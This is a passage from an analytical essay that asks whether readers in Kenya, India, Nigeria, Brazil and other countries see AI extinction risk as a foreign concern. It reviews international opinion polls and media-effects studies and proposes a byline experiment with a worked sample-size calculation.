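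A newspaper that cancels AFP because it is running out of money will probably dismiss reporters too, so it will publish fewer staff-written articles for reasons unrelated to AFP. A better test would be a case where the agency closed a language service or a contract dispute suddenly cut off several clients. Researchers should also check whether any extra staff-written articles contain interviews with local people or merely reword what other websites have published.

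Many editors keep a daily list of planned stories, which could show what they would have assigned without the agency report. If a Nairobi editor's list for 12 September included an interview with a Kenyan AI researcher, and the editor crossed it out when AFP's report arrived, that would be direct evidence that the report displaced local reporting. If the editor added the interview the next morning because of AFP's report, that would show the report had prompted local reporting instead.

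## Whether readers see the danger as a foreign concern

Bylines and quotations show what newspapers printed, but not what readers made of it. Someone in Nairobi might read AFP's report on the calls for a slowdown and give it little thought because they consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely, or possible but less important than unemployment and crime. They see the danger as a foreign concern only if they think it is serious but a matter for Americans.

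All three beliefs can produce the same low level of concern in a poll, but a newspaper could address only one of them by using more local names and sources. A Kenyan byline doesn't give readers a better reason to think that people could lose control of an AI system, or make extinction more urgent to them than next month's rent.

Human extinction would include Kenyans, so it can't be only a foreign concern. But people may expect smaller disasters, such as an AI agent shutting down a bank's computers, to happen only near the laboratories. They may also accept that a disaster would reach them and still consider it Washington's job to prevent it. A survey would need to ask separately whether people expect to be harmed and who they think is responsible for prevention, since a Kenyan who expects harm but has no say in the matter is in a very different position from one who expects to be spared.

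### What surveys have measured

No pollster seems to have asked a national sample in India, Africa or Latin America whether an AI catastrophe would concern their own country. Poll questions of any kind about AI catastrophe are rare. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an index of published polls, listed 13 questions from ten countries on concern about extinction or catastrophic risk. It separately listed five questions from two countries on how people perceive the risk of extinction.

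The best recent survey covering all seven large countries discussed here is about AI in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, an average of about 1,180 per country, between January and April 2025. In these seven countries, interviewers met people face to face. They briefly explained what AI is, asked how much people had heard about it, and then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". They also asked how much people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively.

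| Country | Heard nothing about AI | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust the US to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% | 64% |
| Kenya | 49% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% | 62% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| South Africa | 34% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 64% | 50% |
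| Argentina | 28% | 39% | 41% | 13% | 33% | 35% |
| Brazil | 30% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% | 35% |
| Mexico | 27% | 35% | 47% | 13% | 50% | 24% |
| United States | 5% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% | 44% |

Attitudes differ across these countries. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, while Indians were less than half as likely to be mainly concerned (19%). Excluding the quarter of Indians who gave no answer raises that figure only to about 26%.

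Many of the answers can't reflect news coverage. In Kenya 49% had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% declined to say how it made them feel. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults gave an opinion on a technology they had just learned about from the interviewer. Their answers may reflect their attitude to new machines, but are very little evidence of how AFP has affected their view of the risks.

Among Nigerians, 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the European Union, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. This probably reflects a low opinion of their own government more than a belief that AI is a foreign matter. Poushter and colleagues found that people's trust in each foreign regulator closely followed their general view of it.

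Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026), which asks people to pick the most worrying issues in their country, comes closer to measuring how AI ranks among their worries. In June, unemployment came first in South Africa (65%), Argentina (57%) and India (46%), and crime came first in Mexico (59%) and Brazil (47%). People can rank the danger of extinction from AI below these problems without seeing it as a foreign concern.

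AI ranks higher when people are asked to look further ahead. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. Lost jobs, misuse and loss of human control were among the most common fears, and many people described AI that "takes control". The idea of losing control has therefore spread well beyond California, though the published summary doesn't show how common it is in each country.

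Two other polls asked about AI's effect on the respondent's own country, but only about its overall effect. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked in 2019 and 2021 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The 2021 poll surveyed about 125,000 people in 121 countries, and 39% expected AI to mostly help while 28% expected it to mostly harm. Both surveys came before ChatGPT and nearly all the coverage discussed here.

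Gallup published results from 37 countries in September 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of them. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. If anything, people seem more hopeful about their own lives than about their country, so they don't seem to see AI as a problem only for other countries. But a question limited to people who know about AI would leave out about half of Kenyans.

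Better data may come soon from Gallup, which is working with Microsoft to ask about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. Gallup has warned that a question people in one country easily understand can confuse people in another, and that many people have heard of AI without ever using it.

### How the wording changes the answer

In rich countries, poll results on the likelihood of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the wording of the question. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked people in several Western countries for the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war (*English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*).

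These results are compatible, because someone can think that AI might destroy humanity and still think that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to. But a journalist who compared the American 63% with a Kenyan 12% from a question like YouGov's would wrongly conclude that Kenyans aren't worried. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, likewise found that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

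People's confidence in AI also depends on what it is called. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51% of people had confidence in AI built for a single task, such as translation or filtering spam, but confidence dropped when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". People who approve of AI in a general poll may therefore be afraid of the systems that the warnings are about.

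The table sorts the surveys by the belief they bear on. None measures whether people think a catastrophe would spare their own country.

| Source | What people judged | Belief it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard, on the Politico poll | Whether AI could really destroy humanity | Likelihood of catastrophe |
| YouGov | The three likeliest causes of extinction | Likelihood compared with other causes |
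| Ipsos, *What Worries the World* | The most worrying issues in their country | Priority of nearer harms |
| Zhang and Johnson, on Public First | Top concerns for the next five years | Priority of AI in general |
| Poushter and colleagues, feelings | AI's growing use in daily life | General mood about AI |
| Poushter and colleagues, trust | Which governments can regulate AI | Partly responsibility, mostly opinion of each government |
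| World Risk Poll | Help or harm to people in their country | AI's overall effect at home |
| Chalfant, on Gallup | Effect on daily life and on their country | AI's overall effect at home |

### Who answers online

Online polls reach only internet users, and in poorer countries the people who join survey panels tend to be better educated and more urban than the general population. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, including about 1,000 each in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, but none in Kenya. It used its own panels, partners' panels and river sampling, which recruits people through links on websites they are visiting.

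This kind of online sample probably makes a country look more familiar with AI and more positive about it than it is. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited about AI, and that less educated people were generally more concerned. A third of Nigerians had heard nothing about AI, and few of them are likely to take an online survey about it.

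Changes over time are more reliable, as long as the pollster recruits people in the same way each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed. The skew towards educated city dwellers can't easily explain the rise, because it should have been about the same in both years. Across all the countries, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 55% to 59%. Hope and worry can evidently grow together, and a single scale from positive to negative would hide this.

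### Why people might worry less

Imported news is only one possible cause of low concern, and others have better evidence. One is that people in poorer countries expect more from AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Policy Magazine attributed a similar gap to hopes for better access to health care, public services and finance. Nigeria was the most optimistic country in the Public First poll, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

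If your nearest doctor is 60 kilometres away, an AI system that can examine a rash is very useful, and you may accept more risk to get it. You could weigh the risks and benefits this way and still fully expect any disaster to reach your village. But hope can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilians were among the most optimistic people in one survey and among the most concerned in another.

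A second possible cause is that few of these countries have a laboratory building the most advanced systems. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll, including Britain, Canada and France, thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. People in many countries apparently see the leading developers as foreign, as they are for most countries.

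A Ghanaian who says "the Americans and the Chinese will decide" may therefore be describing the world accurately, whatever the local newspaper prints. Ajay Kumar's column in Business Standard argued that countries without such laboratories can come to see little role for themselves. Pollsters could distinguish this sense of powerlessness from a feeling of safety by asking people whether an AI disaster abroad would seriously harm their country and whether their government can do anything to prevent one. Anyone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second feels powerless but doesn't see the danger as a foreign concern.

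Many people also get little of their news from newspapers. Someone in Lagos may learn about the danger from a clip of Geoffrey Hinton that a cousin forwarded on WhatsApp, with no byline or agency credit. Others follow AI researchers on X. If newspapers reach only a small part of the public, where they get their articles can't have much direct effect on a national poll, although newspapers may still influence the broadcasters and online personalities other people follow.

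A researcher could test this by comparing regular newspaper readers with people of similar age and education who get their news from social media. If both groups felt equally distant from the danger, imported newspaper copy probably wouldn't be the cause. If newspaper readers felt more distant, imported copy would be a more likely cause, though people who choose to read newspapers may differ in other ways.

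### Trust in foreign reports

In *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025) combined collections of real and fake Indian news and counted how many articles in each group contained words such as "United States" and "Trump". They did not test readers, so the paper does not show whether Indians trust foreign news more, though its title suggests they do.

"United States" appeared in 5.08% of the real articles and 1.23% of the fake ones. The figures for "Britain" were 1.34% and 0.27%. The researchers concluded that Indian news about rich countries is less likely to be fake. They suggested that people pay for fake news to influence a local audience, so they have little reason to pay for stories that mislead Indian voters about an American election.

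That reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is thin. About 95% of the real articles didn't mention the United States either, and the real and fake articles seem to come from collections that different people assembled for different purposes. More importantly, foreign news can be accurate without readers believing it, and neither its accuracy nor their belief shows whether they think it concerns them.

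Psychologists have long tested how the named source of a text affects whether readers believe it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles with different attributions. They attributed an article on whether an atomic submarine could be built either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students' opinions moved further towards the article when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

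Pravda was foreign, but it was also the newspaper of a hostile government, so its effect doesn't predict how Nigerians will react to AFP. Many may trust a big foreign agency more than a local paper they suspect of taking money from politicians. A foreign byline could then make a warning seem more believable but less relevant. An experiment that measured only trust or only relevance would miss one of these effects.

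Local details may not always make people care more about a danger. In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (2015), Adrian Brügger, Suraje Dessai and colleagues argued that presenting climate change as close to home doesn't reliably increase people's willingness to act. But the research they discussed was mostly about where the damage would happen, whereas a byline tells readers who wrote the story.

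Experiments on AI news in these regions are scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. About 28% covered the United States and 5.6% India, and 31 (12.4%) were survey experiments. If the experiments were spread across countries like the other studies, about two would be Indian. Almost none of the research covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that most extinction warnings are about.

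### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics fear that stories about extinction make people worry less about harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits.

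The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It also weakens the argument that imported warnings about extinction leave readers indifferent to deepfakes or job losses.

The result may not hold in Kenya or India. Most of the American and British participants had probably already heard a good deal about AI's present harms, so a single extinction story was unlikely to displace those worries. In the Pew survey, 47% of Americans and 41% of Britons had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans. People whose first story about AI is about extinction may come to see AI mainly in those terms, or they could become curious about its more ordinary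 dangers.

A larger limitation is that the experiments don't address the complaint about imported news. Hoes and Gilardi tested how a few headlines affect readers' thinking, not whether an editor who runs AFP's story on extinction drops a local investigation.

Extinction warnings could also be harmless but ineffective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people who want the public to demand regulation should talk about nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. That could be right even if Hoes and Gilardi are too. A reader in São Paulo might worry about both extinction and losing a job, but write to a politician only about the job.

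### The missing experiment

A researcher could test whether a story's source affects how foreign the danger seems by showing randomly chosen people in one country three versions of the same warning. In Kenya, for example, one group would see it with an AFP byline. A second group would see the same text under a Kenyan journalist's name. A third would see the Kenyan byline, with the American expert quoted in the story replaced by a Kenyan one, perhaps one of the AI safety researchers already working in Nairobi.

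The expert should use exactly the same words as the American. If the Kenyan expert also explained what a disaster would do to Kenyan banks, the researcher couldn't tell whether readers had responded to the person or to the banks. For the same reason the dateline should stay the same in all three versions. Afterwards everyone would answer separate questions about:

- how likely an AI catastrophe is
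- how it ranks against unemployment, crime and present harms from AI
- whether it would seriously harm people in Kenya
- whether the Kenyan government should do something about it
- how far they trust the article

Suppose that half of the people who see the AFP byline say a catastrophe would seriously harm Kenyans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need this many people in each group:

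(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when people are evenly split, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' figures. Three groups would need about 4,710 people, roughly four times Pew's average sample per country. Detecting a ten-point change would take only about 390 people per group.

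A five-point effect may be optimistic, because many people don't look at bylines. If only 40% noticed the name and it changed their answers by ten points, the overall change would be four points, and each group would need about 2,450 people. The researcher could ask afterwards who remembered the byline, but dropping everyone else from the analysis would undo the random assignment, because people who notice a foreign name may differ from people who notice a local one.

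With three groups, the researcher also couldn't tell whether a local expert helps when the byline is foreign. This matters because it is much easier for an editor in Nairobi to add a quotation to AFP's text than to replace the whole report. The researcher could test this by adding a fourth group, with an AFP byline and a Kenyan expert, which would bring the total to about 6,280.

The experiment should test people who read news, in the languages they read it in. An English-language online panel would be cheap, but it would mostly test educated people in Nairobi, who may already feel closer to San Francisco than a Swahili reader in Kitui does. Interviewers with printed pages or tablets could reach both groups.

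Suppose 50% of people who saw the AFP byline thought the danger would reach Kenya, compared with 51% of those who saw the Kenyan byline and 58% of those who saw both the Kenyan byline and a Kenyan expert. Rewriting agency copy under a local name would then do almost nothing to make the danger feel closer, while spending an hour on the phone with a local researcher would help a good deal. If all three figures were about 50%, editors would have little reason to expect either change to help, and hopes for development or the lack of local laboratories would look like better explanations for low concern.
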